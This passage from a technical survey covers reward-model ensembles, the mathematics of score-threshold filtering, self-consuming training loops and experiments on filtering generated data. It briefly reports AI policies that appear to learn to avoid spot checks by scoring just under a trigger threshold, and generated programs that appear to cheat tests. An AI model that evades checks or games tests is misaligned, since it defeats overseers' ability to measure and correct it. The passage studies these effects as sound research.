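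An ensemble replaces one reward model with several. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. If three models score a response 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, the average is 1.4 but the lowest is 0.4, so under the second method a response scores well only if every model gives it a high score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls the general idea pessimism, and proposes that a single reward model output a distribution of possible scores, from which a developer can calculate a cautious score.

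According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), experiments by Coste and colleagues showed that cautious ways of combining an ensemble's scores can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when the labels are noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Ensembles help less when their members share errors. Averaging five models with unrelated errors of equal size cuts the error variance by 80 percent, but if the errors correlate at 0.8, the reduction is only 16 percent. In 2022 Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all the members came from the same language model. Ensembles also take more compute to train or run.

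Refreshed preference data address the cause more directly. The developer stops training, collects new comparisons of the policy's current responses, trains a new reward model on them and continues. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds

$$\beta\,d\log k$$

to the final gold score. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.2$ and $d=5$, four rounds would raise it from 3.4 to 4.8. They derived this gain from the formula and did not measure it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated rounds did reduce overoptimisation, by less each time.

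Wang and colleagues tested a way to add new judgements without retraining the reward model. During training, they replaced the proxy score of randomly chosen responses with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set amount. They kept the expected penalty constant, so penalties were larger when checks were rarer. Raising the share of checked responses from 2 to 20 percent increased the policy's win rate with independent LLM judges by about 4 points, while rare checks with large penalties barely helped.

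The main training runs in the study each scored about 307,000 responses. If people had to make these judgements, checking 20 percent of the responses would take about 61,000 judgements per run, nearly as many as OpenAI collected for its whole summarisation dataset. Targeting suspicious responses was no more efficient per check than choosing responses at random. Wang and colleagues also found a small excess of responses just below the threshold that triggered a targeted check, which they read as a first sign that the policies had learned to avoid these checks.

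## The mathematics of a score threshold

Filtering by score is a form of optimisation that needs no training loop. A developer generates a pool of prompts and responses, scores each pair, and keeps only those whose score meets the threshold, $r(x,y)\ge\tau$. The retention rate $\alpha$, the share of pairs that pass, alone determines how far the kept data differ from the pool.

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing a particular pair from the pool. Removing the failures doesn't change the odds between any two pairs that pass, so the probability of each one grows by the same factor:

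$$p_\tau(x,y)=\begin{cases}p(x,y)/\alpha & \text{if } r(x,y)\ge\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the kept data, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. That ratio is $1/\alpha$ for every kept pair, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\tau\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Keeping the top half of pairs by score gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the unfiltered data, keeping the top 10 percent gives 2.30, and keeping the top 1 percent gives 4.61. Scoring pairs by their number of commas would give the same divergence at the same retention rate, so the divergence measures how much a filter changes the data, not whether it improves them. Discarding 90 percent at random gives zero divergence, because every pair is equally likely to be kept.

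Best-of-10 also keeps one response in ten, but its KL divergence from the model, given by $\log N-(N-1)/N$, is only 1.40 nats. It is lower than the threshold's because best-of-10 always keeps a response, even in the 35 percent of batches ($0.9^{10}$) where none of the ten samples is in the top tenth of responses to that prompt. Best-of-N also selects higher-ranking responses on average for the same divergence. The average best-of-10 winner outscores 91 percent of the model's responses to the prompt. A threshold with a divergence of 1.40 nats keeps the top 24.6 percent, and its average kept response outscores only 88 percent.

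*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-N formula is an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value, as earlier work had assumed. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely response, so it is negligible for long answers that a model would almost never repeat but can be large for one-word answers. The threshold formula is exact in both cases, as long as $\alpha$ is the share of responses that actually passed.

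### Which prompts survive

A threshold changes the mix of prompts as well as the responses to them. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the retention rate among responses to prompt $x$. The prompt's share of the data changes by a factor of $\alpha(x)/\alpha$, and each kept response to it becomes $1/\alpha(x)$ times as likely. The divergence splits accordingly:

$$\log\frac{1}{\alpha}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\tau}\!\left[\log\frac{\alpha(x)}{\alpha}\right]}_{\text{change of prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\tau}\!\left[\log\frac{1}{\alpha(x)}\right]}_{\text{change of responses}}.$$

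Suppose that half of a pool is cooking questions, 90 percent of which pass the filter, and the other half is tax questions, 10 percent of which pass. The filter keeps half of the pool, so the KL divergence of the kept data from the pool is $\log 2=0.69$ nats. Cooking questions make up 90 percent of the kept data. This change in the prompts accounts for $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2=0.37$ nats, more than half of the total, and the change in the responses accounts for the other 0.33.

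The answers about tax may be worse, in which case the filter should drop more of them. But the constant $c(x)$, which pairwise training does not determine, can produce the same result. If the scores for both topics are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at their common mean, half of each passes. Adding 1.28 to every cooking score and subtracting 1.28 from every tax score changes the retention rates to 90 percent for cooking and 10 percent for tax, without changing any comparison between two answers to the same question.

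Suppose that half of the variance in scores is between prompts, which is within the range that *Poolwise* measured, and that all distributions are normal. Keeping the top 10 percent of examples then gives a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the original data, of which 0.83 nats come from the change in the mix of prompts. About 77 percent of the kept examples come from the quarter of prompts with the highest average scores.

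Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since developers use it to pick the better one. On that view, an ordinary classifier trained to predict the winner can replace the Bradley-Terry model. The argument works for best-of-N but not for a threshold shared by all prompts.

Ranking the responses to each prompt separately avoids the problem. If the developer keeps the top half for every prompt, the constant cancels and the prompt mix stays the same. However, this rule keeps half the responses to a prompt even when all of them are bad, and discards half even when all of them are good. Another option is to keep the common threshold but generate more responses on topics that rarely pass it, until each topic meets its quota. The table compares the three methods for the example above.

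| Rule | Generated (cooking / tax) | Kept (cooking / tax) | Change of prompts (nats) | Change of responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1,000 / 1,000 | 900 / 100 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Top half for each prompt | 1,000 / 1,000 | 500 / 500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One threshold, equal quotas | 1,000 / 9,000 | 900 / 900 | 0 | 1.20 |

Quotas restore the balance of topics but require generating nine times as many tax answers. The total divergence goes up because half of the kept data now come from selecting only one response in ten. Quotas also leave the cutoff for tax unchanged. If the reward model scores tax answers uniformly too low, the developer generates 9,000 responses to correct an error that a separate threshold for each topic would have removed.

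Subtracting the score of a baseline response to the same prompt, $r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})$, also cancels the constant. The threshold then sets a minimum predicted chance of beating the baseline, which is 82 percent for a threshold of 1.5. But the mix of prompts in the filtered data depends on the baseline, because more responses pass where the baseline is weak. If the baseline is a single sample from the generator and happens to score unusually high, it can block nearly every other response to that prompt. The average score of eight samples has about a third of the standard deviation of a single score. A human-written baseline would be steadier, but the developer would again have to pay for references.

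### Selection on a noisy score

A threshold raises the average score by construction. How much it raises quality depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose score and quality are jointly normal, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, with a correlation of $\rho$. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then $\rho s$. If $z$ is the cutoff that leaves a share $\alpha$ above it, and $\varphi$ is the normal density, the kept responses have an average score of $\varphi(z)/\alpha$ and an average quality of $\rho\,\varphi(z)/\alpha$. With a correlation of 0.6:

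| Kept | Divergence (nats) | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Kept responses of below-average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 30% |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 10% |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 2.67 | 1.60 | 2.5% |

At every threshold, therefore, forty percent of the gain in score does not reflect better quality. Quality still improves as the filter gets stricter, but going from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent adds only about as much as going from the top half to the top 10 percent, and it keeps a tenth of the remaining data instead of a fifth.

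A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for a decent scorer. *UniScale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between a verifier's score and whether an answer was correct, over 105,840 answers to 210 questions. A random correct answer outscored a random wrong one about 81 percent of the time. Correlations run lower with a yes-or-no outcome than with a continuous one, so 0.51 would correspond to about 0.63 if half of the answers were correct and a normally distributed quality lay behind the labels. But the figure pools all the questions, so some of it may come from the verifier recognising easy questions rather than distinguishing good from bad answers to the same question.

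The normal model also assumes that errors are equally common at every score. Strict filtering works much less well if errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose that one response in 200 is only average in quality but has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all unflawed responses. Such responses make up 1 percent of the data if the developer keeps the top half, 5 percent of the top 10 percent, and half of the top 1 percent. The gains in quality become 0.48, 1.01 and 0.87, so the strictest filter now produces worse data than the middle one. If the developer keeps only the top 0.5 percent, every response is flawed and the gain is zero. Yet only about one random pair in a hundred contains a flawed response, so the flaws would barely affect measured pairwise accuracy.

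Reinforcement learning has shown a similar pattern. In one run by Wang and colleagues, 7 percent of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain after 50 steps, and this share rose to 39 percent after 600. Under the normal model, the share would have stayed constant. However, a policy in training can learn to write new flawed responses, while a single round of filtering can only select from those already in the pool.

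### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold raises the average quality of the examples as long as quality rises with score, but it leaves fewer examples and less variety. To keep 10,000 examples, a developer must generate 20,000 if half pass the threshold and a million if 1 percent pass. If all the responses to a prompt are equally likely, keeping a share $\alpha$ of them lowers the entropy, a standard measure of diversity, by $\log(1/\alpha)$. A prompt can also lose all its responses. With four responses to each tax question and a pass rate of 10 percent, 66 percent of the questions are left with no answer.

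Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out part of this trade for linear regression, where a model learns a set of coefficients. They fit it to some real data, let it generate new examples, and have a verifier discard the examples that don't fit its own idea of the coefficients. A model refitted to the rest has an error with three parts:

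- random variation from the finite number of kept examples, which shrinks in proportion to that number
- random variation inherited from the original real data, which the filter reduces
- bias, which the filter adds if the verifier's idea is wrong

Filtering helps when it removes more variation than it adds bias. Keeping more examples reduces only the variation, so beyond some point a developer gains little from a larger pool and would do better to improve the scorer.

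If a developer has labelled some responses as good or bad, precision and recall describe the choice more concretely. Precision is the share of kept responses that are good, and recall is the share of good responses that the filter keeps. Let $g$ be the share of good responses in the pool, $t$ the share of good ones that pass and $f$ the share of bad ones that pass. Recall is $t$, and

$$\alpha=tg+f(1-g),\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{tg}{tg+f(1-g)}.$$

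*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same quantities to analyse systems that sample answers until a verifier accepts one. Suppose a lenient threshold passes 90 percent of good responses and 40 percent of bad ones, and a strict one passes 50 and 10 percent. The results depend heavily on the share of responses that were good to begin with.

| Threshold | Good in the pool | Retention | Recall | Precision |
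|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 70% | 90% | 77% |
| Strict | 60% | 34% | 50% | 88% |
| Lenient | 10% | 45% | 90% | 20% |
| Strict | 10% | 14% | 50% | 36% |

A threshold that a developer tuned on easy questions can therefore let through mostly bad answers to hard ones. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because 64 percent of those that pass the strict threshold on the hard questions are still bad. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that the verifier's accuracy and the generator's coverage (how well its samples include good responses) together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

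If training on a bad example does $c$ times as much harm as training on a good one does good, the developer should keep a response when its probability of being good is at least $c/(1+c)$. That is 50 percent when $c = 1$ and 90 percent when $c = 9$. The developer can use the labelled sample to find the score that corresponds to this probability, but can measure $c$ only with a training experiment. The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 labelled examples among the kept responses, an estimated precision of 88 percent is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.

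In one idealised setting, theory gives a minimum precision. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a model that labels real inputs as one of two classes and is wrong at a rate of $e$. A verifier then keeps correct labels with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A new classifier trained on the kept examples becomes perfect if the error rate is below

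$$e^*=\frac{1}{1+f/t},$$

and above that point it learns the exact opposite of the truth. Rearranged, the condition says that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones among the kept data, which is to say that precision must exceed 50 percent. The breaking point is an error rate of 50 percent without a filter, 69 percent with the lenient threshold above and 83 percent with the strict one. Recall doesn't matter, because the theory assumes unlimited data.

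The result also requires linear classifiers, suitably regular inputs, equal error rates for both classes and a verifier that decides on each example separately. With two classes, the correct labels outweigh a minority of wrong ones. The same does not hold for open-ended text, where a model can learn a habit such as flattery from a minority of its examples, so a precision of 51 percent would be a poor target for chat data. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with finite data and a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more.

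Feng and colleagues also used $e^*$ to predict results in less idealised settings. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, then used it to generate up to 10 million more. A model trained on all of these did worse than the generator, but perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. With imperfect filters, the new model overtook the generator at an $e^*$ of about 0.65. They call this close to the generator's error rate, but the 20.2 percent accuracy they report for the generator elsewhere implies an error rate of about 0.80.

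Feng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 on an eighth of a news summary dataset, then used it to summarise all the articles. A model trained on only the summaries most predictable to Llama 2 itself outperformed the generator. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, did about as well as random selection, so a stronger model is not automatically a better filter. They attribute the success of self-selection to a change in the articles, not to better summaries of the same articles, since the filter chose from many articles that the generator had not trained on.

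### Repeated rounds of filtering

A developer can train a model on filtered data, then repeat the process with the new model's responses. If each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, a fixed threshold has no effect after the first round, because every response already passes. A fixed retention rate continues to select higher-scoring responses, so three rounds that each keep the top 10 percent leave the top 0.1 percent of the original responses, a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original distribution. A real model will still generate some responses below the threshold after the first round, but a fixed retention rate is riskier than a fixed threshold if the highest scores are the least reliable.

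*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer version. Its motivating example is an image generator that shows users several pictures and is later trained on the ones they choose. In each round the model produces $K$ candidates, one of them wins with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model learns from the winners. In the limit of large $K$, each round multiplies the probability of every response by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$. After $t$ rounds the factor is proportional to $e^{tr}$, so the model matches the solution of the standard reinforcement learning objective with $\beta=1/t$. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, although the developer never sets one. If the two egg answers start out equally likely, the better one has a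 probability of 99 percent after three rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by an amount at least proportional to its variance, and that the variance falls to zero. In the limit, only responses with the highest possible score remain. The proof assumes a single fixed, bounded reward, unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. If the reward used for selection mistakenly gives its highest scores to poor responses, the loop converges on those responses.

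Mixing in reference data, such as human-written examples, limits the drift. If the curated share of the training data is below $1/K$, the divergence from the reference data stays under a fixed bound no matter how many rounds follow. With two candidates and one third of the data curated, the bound is 0.69 nats. Ferbach and colleagues also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a classifier's confidence as the reward. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, although the reward was not designed to favour any, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven over ten rounds. When they mixed in real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose. But reference data may not help against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount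 of real data was insufficient when attackers had curated the rest.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, relax the assumption of a single fixed reward by choosing at random between two reward functions for each selection. If one favours short answers and is used 60 percent of the time, and the other favours detailed answers, the model can settle near a 60 to 40 mix without any real data. The mix is exactly 60 to 40 only if neither reward boosts the answers favoured by the other. If each gives those answers at most a tenth of the boost it gives its own, the share of short answers ends up between 56 and 67 percent. The proof also assumes that responses outside the two favoured groups lose share in every round, which rules out compromise answers that score well enough on both rewards to keep their share. Averaging the two scores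 would not have the same effect, because the average is a single reward and the loop would again converge on its maximum.

People's preferences may also change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the loop by letting preferences drift towards the model's typical output. Without reference data, any kind of output with a large enough head start can take over, and users come to prefer it. Scores would then look excellent, because the judges' preferences have converged with the model's output. With enough reference data, the system always reaches the same stable state, wherever it starts. For moderately sharp preferences, the constant in the proof is about 139, so this guarantee holds only if curated data makes up less than 1 percent of the mix. That condition is sufficient but probably much stricter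 than necessary.

Yi and colleagues study repeated rounds of training in which a verifier accepts or rejects examples. In their regression model, the coefficients converge to the values built into the verifier, whether or not those are correct. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change those values. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model therefore improves at first, as random errors shrink, but may later get worse as its coefficients approach the biased values. A developer who judged the filter by its first round would miss any later decline.

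Experiments on such loops remain small, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) notes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated filtering as a protection against collapse, the decline in quality when models train repeatedly on their own output. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds. In each round, for each digit, they kept the 10% of generated images that a verifier rated most realistic, so that easy digits would not crowd out the others. The generator's distance from real images fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 digits, so the filter passed on information that the generator had never seen. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

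## Experiments on filtering generated responses

It is hard to show that filtering by score improved a dataset, because filtering also makes the dataset smaller. *ToolRM* (2025), a paper on a family of outcome reward models for language models that call external tools, includes an experiment that separates the two effects. Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples raised a model's average accuracy from 54.0 to 61.0 percent. Fine-tuning on the 8,000 examples that ToolRM-14B scored highest raised it to 62.5 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for a random 8,000. Selecting by score therefore added 4.1 points at the same dataset size. The gain over the full dataset was only 1.5 points because halving the data at random lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

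A fair test compares equal numbers of examples chosen by score and at random. It also needs several thresholds, which the ToolRM experiment lacks. A single threshold can show that a score contains useful information, but a looser or stricter one might have worked better. The test must also measure the outcome with something other than the filtering score, because selecting data by a score tends to inflate that score, just as training on it directly does.

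Translation researchers call this last problem metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) measured it by fine-tuning a small language model, Gemma-2B, on translations selected by different reference-free metrics. Metrics tended to give higher scores to the model trained on their own selections, and related metrics showed the same bias. For example, the version of XCOMET that uses references gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected by the reference-free version. Still, filtered data scored better than random samples on most metrics, including those that only count matching words. The results support filtering, but they don't show which metric makes the best filter.

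*CRAFT* (2026), a study of image generation, filtered images using two human-preference scores, HPS and PickScore, and an aesthetic score. Training on the highest-scoring images produced the best model, but HPS and the aesthetic score were also used to evaluate the models, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the filter. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reduced this risk by using CometKiwi only to choose between candidate translations. It evaluated the chosen translations with several reference-based metrics and, for English to Japanese, human ratings. The human ratings are the more independent check because one of the metrics, XCOMET, is related to CometKiwi.

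### ReST and its rising threshold

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, describe an early and detailed example of filtering with a learned score. Their team at Google DeepMind applied it to translation:

1. Train a starting model on human translations.
2. In the Grow step, sample many translations of each source sentence from the current model, add them to the human translations, and score everything with a reward model.
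3. In the Improve step, fine-tune the model on the examples that score above a threshold. Repeat with a higher threshold and a lower learning rate, each time continuing from the previous model.
4. Return to the Grow step with the improved model.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so each Grow step supplies data for several Improve steps. The human translations stay in the pool to keep the model from drifting, but they also have to pass the threshold.

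The reward model was a reference-free version of Metric X, a learned translation metric. Gulcehre and colleagues rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1 and took thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0 keeps everything. They skipped the lower values when they used fewer steps. The first nonzero threshold had to exceed the data's average score, because a model that perfectly imitates examples above such a threshold must score above the old average. This guarantee applies only to the score, and it holds for any threshold above the average, so it doesn't justify a particular value.

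On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset, they sampled 100 translations per source sentence, or 16 million per Grow step. The table gives the reward model's average score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
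| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 71.6 |

Unfiltered samples added 1.0 point, and filtering added another 5.9. This comparison uses the same pool of translations with and without a filter, but it doesn't hold the number of examples fixed. The filtered models also trained for longer, since each Improve step ran for 500,000 updates. At the end of each step, the researchers kept the version of the model with the highest reward. They therefore used Metric X to select the data, select the model and measure the result.

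They also tried a separate threshold for each source sentence, because a single threshold for all sentences may leave hard ones with no examples. Keeping only translations above a given percentile for their sentence worked about as well as the single threshold. Results improved with stricter percentiles, but the gains became small after the 90th, which keeps 10 of the 100 translations. The smaller datasets may have begun to limit the model, or the top tenth may already have scored close to the maximum. Another rule, which placed the threshold between the average and the highest score for each sentence, gave similar results. The schedule of thresholds and the number of Improve steps strongly affected the final reward.

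Human raters then compared each ReST variant with the model trained only on human translations, scoring both translations of a sentence from 0 to 6. Every variant beat the baseline significantly, but the variants ranked differently by human score than by reward. A second Grow step raised the reward by 5.3 points on IWSLT, yet Gulcehre and colleagues concluded from the human scores that one Grow step was the best choice. A variant with a KL penalty in its loss did well with the raters, although plain imitation of the filtered data received a higher reward. The variants differed in loss and number of steps as well as threshold, so the human scores don't establish which threshold people would have preferred.

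BLEU fell by nearly 8 points under PPO but did not change under ReST. ReST therefore avoided the damage that PPO seems to have caused, but the improvement measured by the reward model did not appear in BLEU.

The reward model was also least reliable on bad translations, which a filter most needs to catch. Its scores varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower than among better ones, so some bad translations probably passed the threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model had seen mostly good translations in training. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score, whatever the quality of the original.

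### Filtered and random samples of equal size

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how Atla, a company that builds models for evaluating other models, trained an LLM judge with 8 billion parameters on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. Atla suspected that the quality of four of the largest datasets varied widely, so it scored their examples with ArmoRM, a general reward model trained on preferences. It then compared training on examples chosen by ArmoRM with training on the same number chosen at random, for example 20,000 of each.

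Atla measured how well the resulting judges matched the labels in other datasets, using accuracy for pairwise choices and correlation for grades. Filtering was highly effective for some datasets and less so for others. Atla therefore used trial runs on single datasets to choose a separate threshold for each one and to decide whether to include the filtered data.

This design holds the amount of data fixed and measures success without using ArmoRM. But Atla doesn't report how the effect of filtering changed with the threshold. If it picked each threshold from several trial runs and measured the benefit on the same runs, the benefit will look somewhat larger than it is. The model being trained was a judge, which has to learn to recognise bad responses as well as good ones, so removing low-scoring examples may discard examples it needs. This could explain some of the weak results. A chat model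 that imitates its training responses might gain more from filtering.

Atla also applied the filter to existing public data. It generated written critiques for that data and used a prompted model to check whether each critique matched its verdict.

Other scorers have also helped much more on some tasks than on others. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, using generated examples filtered by rating. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 73.0 to 72.2 percent on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and from 63.3 to 58.8 percent on OK-VQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge. Training on only the lowest-rated examples gave 57.5 percent on OK-VQA, so the ratings contained some information about quality on that dataset. A developer who tested only on ScienceQA might have decided that the filter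 wasn't worth running.

*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) compared random selection with two other ways of choosing data to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One kept an example only if GPT-4o-mini preferred its refined response to the first draft. The other ignored response quality and picked instructions that shared little wording with those already chosen. With 4,000 examples, selection by GPT-4o-mini reached 42.64 percent, about the same as the full dataset, which was more than twice as large. Selection for varied instructions reached 42.43 percent with 8,000 examples. Both methods beat random selection, so a filter should also have to beat a simple method of choosing varied data.

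### Choosing the cutoff

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) tested five score cutoffs with the same amount of training data. The scorer was OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted as an LLM judge, rather than a reward model trained on preferences. An OpenAI agent attempted 1,326 tasks on websites, 16 times each, and GPT-4o filtered out the failed attempts. In the remaining 13,338 attempts, o4-mini graded every step, such as a click or a search, from 0 to 10. A grade of 5 meant that the step was partly correct or not the best available.

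For each cutoff, He and colleagues then assembled 100,000 passing steps and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. The rejected steps remained visible as context, so the model could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. The table shows the share of WebVoyager benchmark tasks that the trained model completed in one attempt, and the share that it completed at least once in four attempts.

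| Cutoff | Success in one attempt (%) | Success within four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 40.2 | 64.9 |
| 5 | 43.3 | 64.2 |
| 6 | 41.3 | 64.2 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 62.7 |

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 4 improved single-attempt success by 10.5 percentage points, but raising it further made little clear difference. The study's results for individual websites imply that it used about 430 test tasks. If each success rate comes from one attempt per task, a rate near 42 percent has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The experiment therefore supports a cutoff of at least 4 but is too imprecise to show whether 5 or 8 is better.

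He and colleagues chose 5 partly because stricter cutoffs need many more attempts to produce 100,000 steps. With a fixed amount of generation, the stricter cutoffs would have yielded less training data and might have done worse.

People also graded 100 randomly chosen steps by hand. They agreed with o4-mini on whether a step deserved at least a 5 in 73 cases, and they judged 52 steps good enough. Of the 47 steps that o4-mini passed, 36 were good by the human grades, so its precision was 77 percent and its recall was 69 percent. If these figures hold for the full dataset, filtering improved it greatly, even though about a quarter of the kept steps were bad.

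In the same study, the researchers trained StepRM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce o4-mini's grades at a lower cost. They filtered a new pool of 200,000 steps once with StepRM and once with o4-mini. On WebVoyager, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on StepRM's selection completed 45.7 percent of tasks, compared with 45.4 percent for o4-mini's selection and 33.4 percent for all the steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same three sets, the figures were 35.4, 38.4 and 27.0 percent, respectively. A trained reward model can thus replace a more expensive judge as a filter, though StepRM learned from another model's grades instead of human preferences.

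Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) checked a threshold against human labels in *FALCON*, which generates questions about databases together with the corresponding queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data. A small model scores how well each question matches its query, and pairs that score at least 0.6 pass the filter. This model is not a preference reward model either. The researchers trained it on more than 9,000 examples, half of which they had deliberately corrupted, with target scores based on similarity in meaning and on whether the question and query refer to the same tables and columns.

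The researchers tested the filter on 181 pairs that people had labelled. They report that a threshold of 0.6 reduces misaligned data from 16 to 4 percent while keeping 92.81 percent of the correct pairs. These figures correspond to 142 of 153 correct pairs and 8 of 28 misaligned pairs passing the filter. The 4 percent is the share of misaligned pairs that passed among all 181 pairs. The error rate in the training data is 5.3 percent, because only 150 pairs passed.

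Lee and colleagues report each method at its best threshold on these 181 examples, so the methods would likely do slightly worse on new data. The filter caught 20 of the 28 misaligned pairs, or 71 percent. With so few misaligned pairs, the true rate could be between about 53 and 85 percent.

A filter can have a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and still miss most of the misaligned pairs. A prompted Llama-3-70B judge scored 91.5 percent, close to the small model's 93.7 percent, but caught only 8 of the 28 misaligned pairs. Keeping all 181 pairs would give a score of 91.6 percent, because most of them are correct.

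A filter can select good data even when its agreement with human labels is low. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What are the Essential Factors in Crafting Effective Long Context Multi-Hop Instruction*, used LLM judges to filter generated questions about long documents, with a threshold set on a validation set. The judges agreed little with human annotations after correction for chance, yet nearly everything they accepted was good. This can happen when a judge rejects many good examples. Suppose that 60 percent of a pool is good, and a filter accepts a third of the good examples and none of the bad ones. Everything it accepts is good, but it agrees with people on only 60 percent of the examples, the same as a filter that accepts everything.

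A threshold can't be transferred from one scorer to another. *Bagpiper* (2026), which describes a model for audio tasks, kept training examples that averaged above 3 on five criteria. This rule kept 75 percent of the pool when Qwen3-235B-A22B graded it and 100 percent when GPT-OSS-120B did. The paper used Qwen because GPT-OSS gave nearly everything a high grade. It also checked that the cutoff removed only the lowest quarter of the scores, but this doesn't show whether those examples were bad. Half of Qwen's grades were below 3.19, so raising the cutoff by 0.2 would have discarded at least half of the data.

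Researchers can also use both labels and training results to choose a threshold. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) did this with a process reward model that identifies questions a small model finds difficult. The researchers compared the reward model's classifications with correctness labels at several thresholds, then measured the accuracy of models trained with different thresholds. Their chosen values gave the highest final accuracy. However, simple heuristics identified correct and incorrect answers about as well as the reward model.

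There is little direct evidence about thresholds for general preference reward models. ReST reports results for many percentile cutoffs, but measures them with the same reward model that did the filtering. Atla used an independent outcome but does not show how it varied with the threshold. WebSTAR does show this, but for a prompted judge rather than a preference reward model. Other studies varied thresholds for different kinds of data. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) varied an ArmoRM threshold for deciding which instructions to rewrite, and *RM-Distiller* (2026) varied the minimum score gap within preference pairs. Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used preference-tuning methods but also one of the least documented, with no standard implementation. Developers may well have run useful comparisons that they haven't published.

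### Variety among the responses that pass

Fine-tuning a model on filtered responses can make its output less varied, even when every kept response is correct. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors. Its developers sampled several programs for each task and discarded any that failed to compile, gave wrong results or appeared to cheat the tests. Fine-tuning on the rest made the model better at following the required task format but "severely constricted the output distribution". This filter tested correctness directly, so errors in a preference score can't explain the loss of variety.

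This loss of variety matters if reinforcement learning follows, because it improves a model by comparing its attempts, and there is little to compare if they are nearly all the same. MusaCoder's developers therefore changed the filter to preserve different ways of writing a correct program. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) tested training data chosen to contain different strategies for competitive programming and story planning. The diverse data improved results when the model could make repeated attempts, and gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Story planning is closer to ordinary chat than programming is, because no test can establish that a plan is correct.

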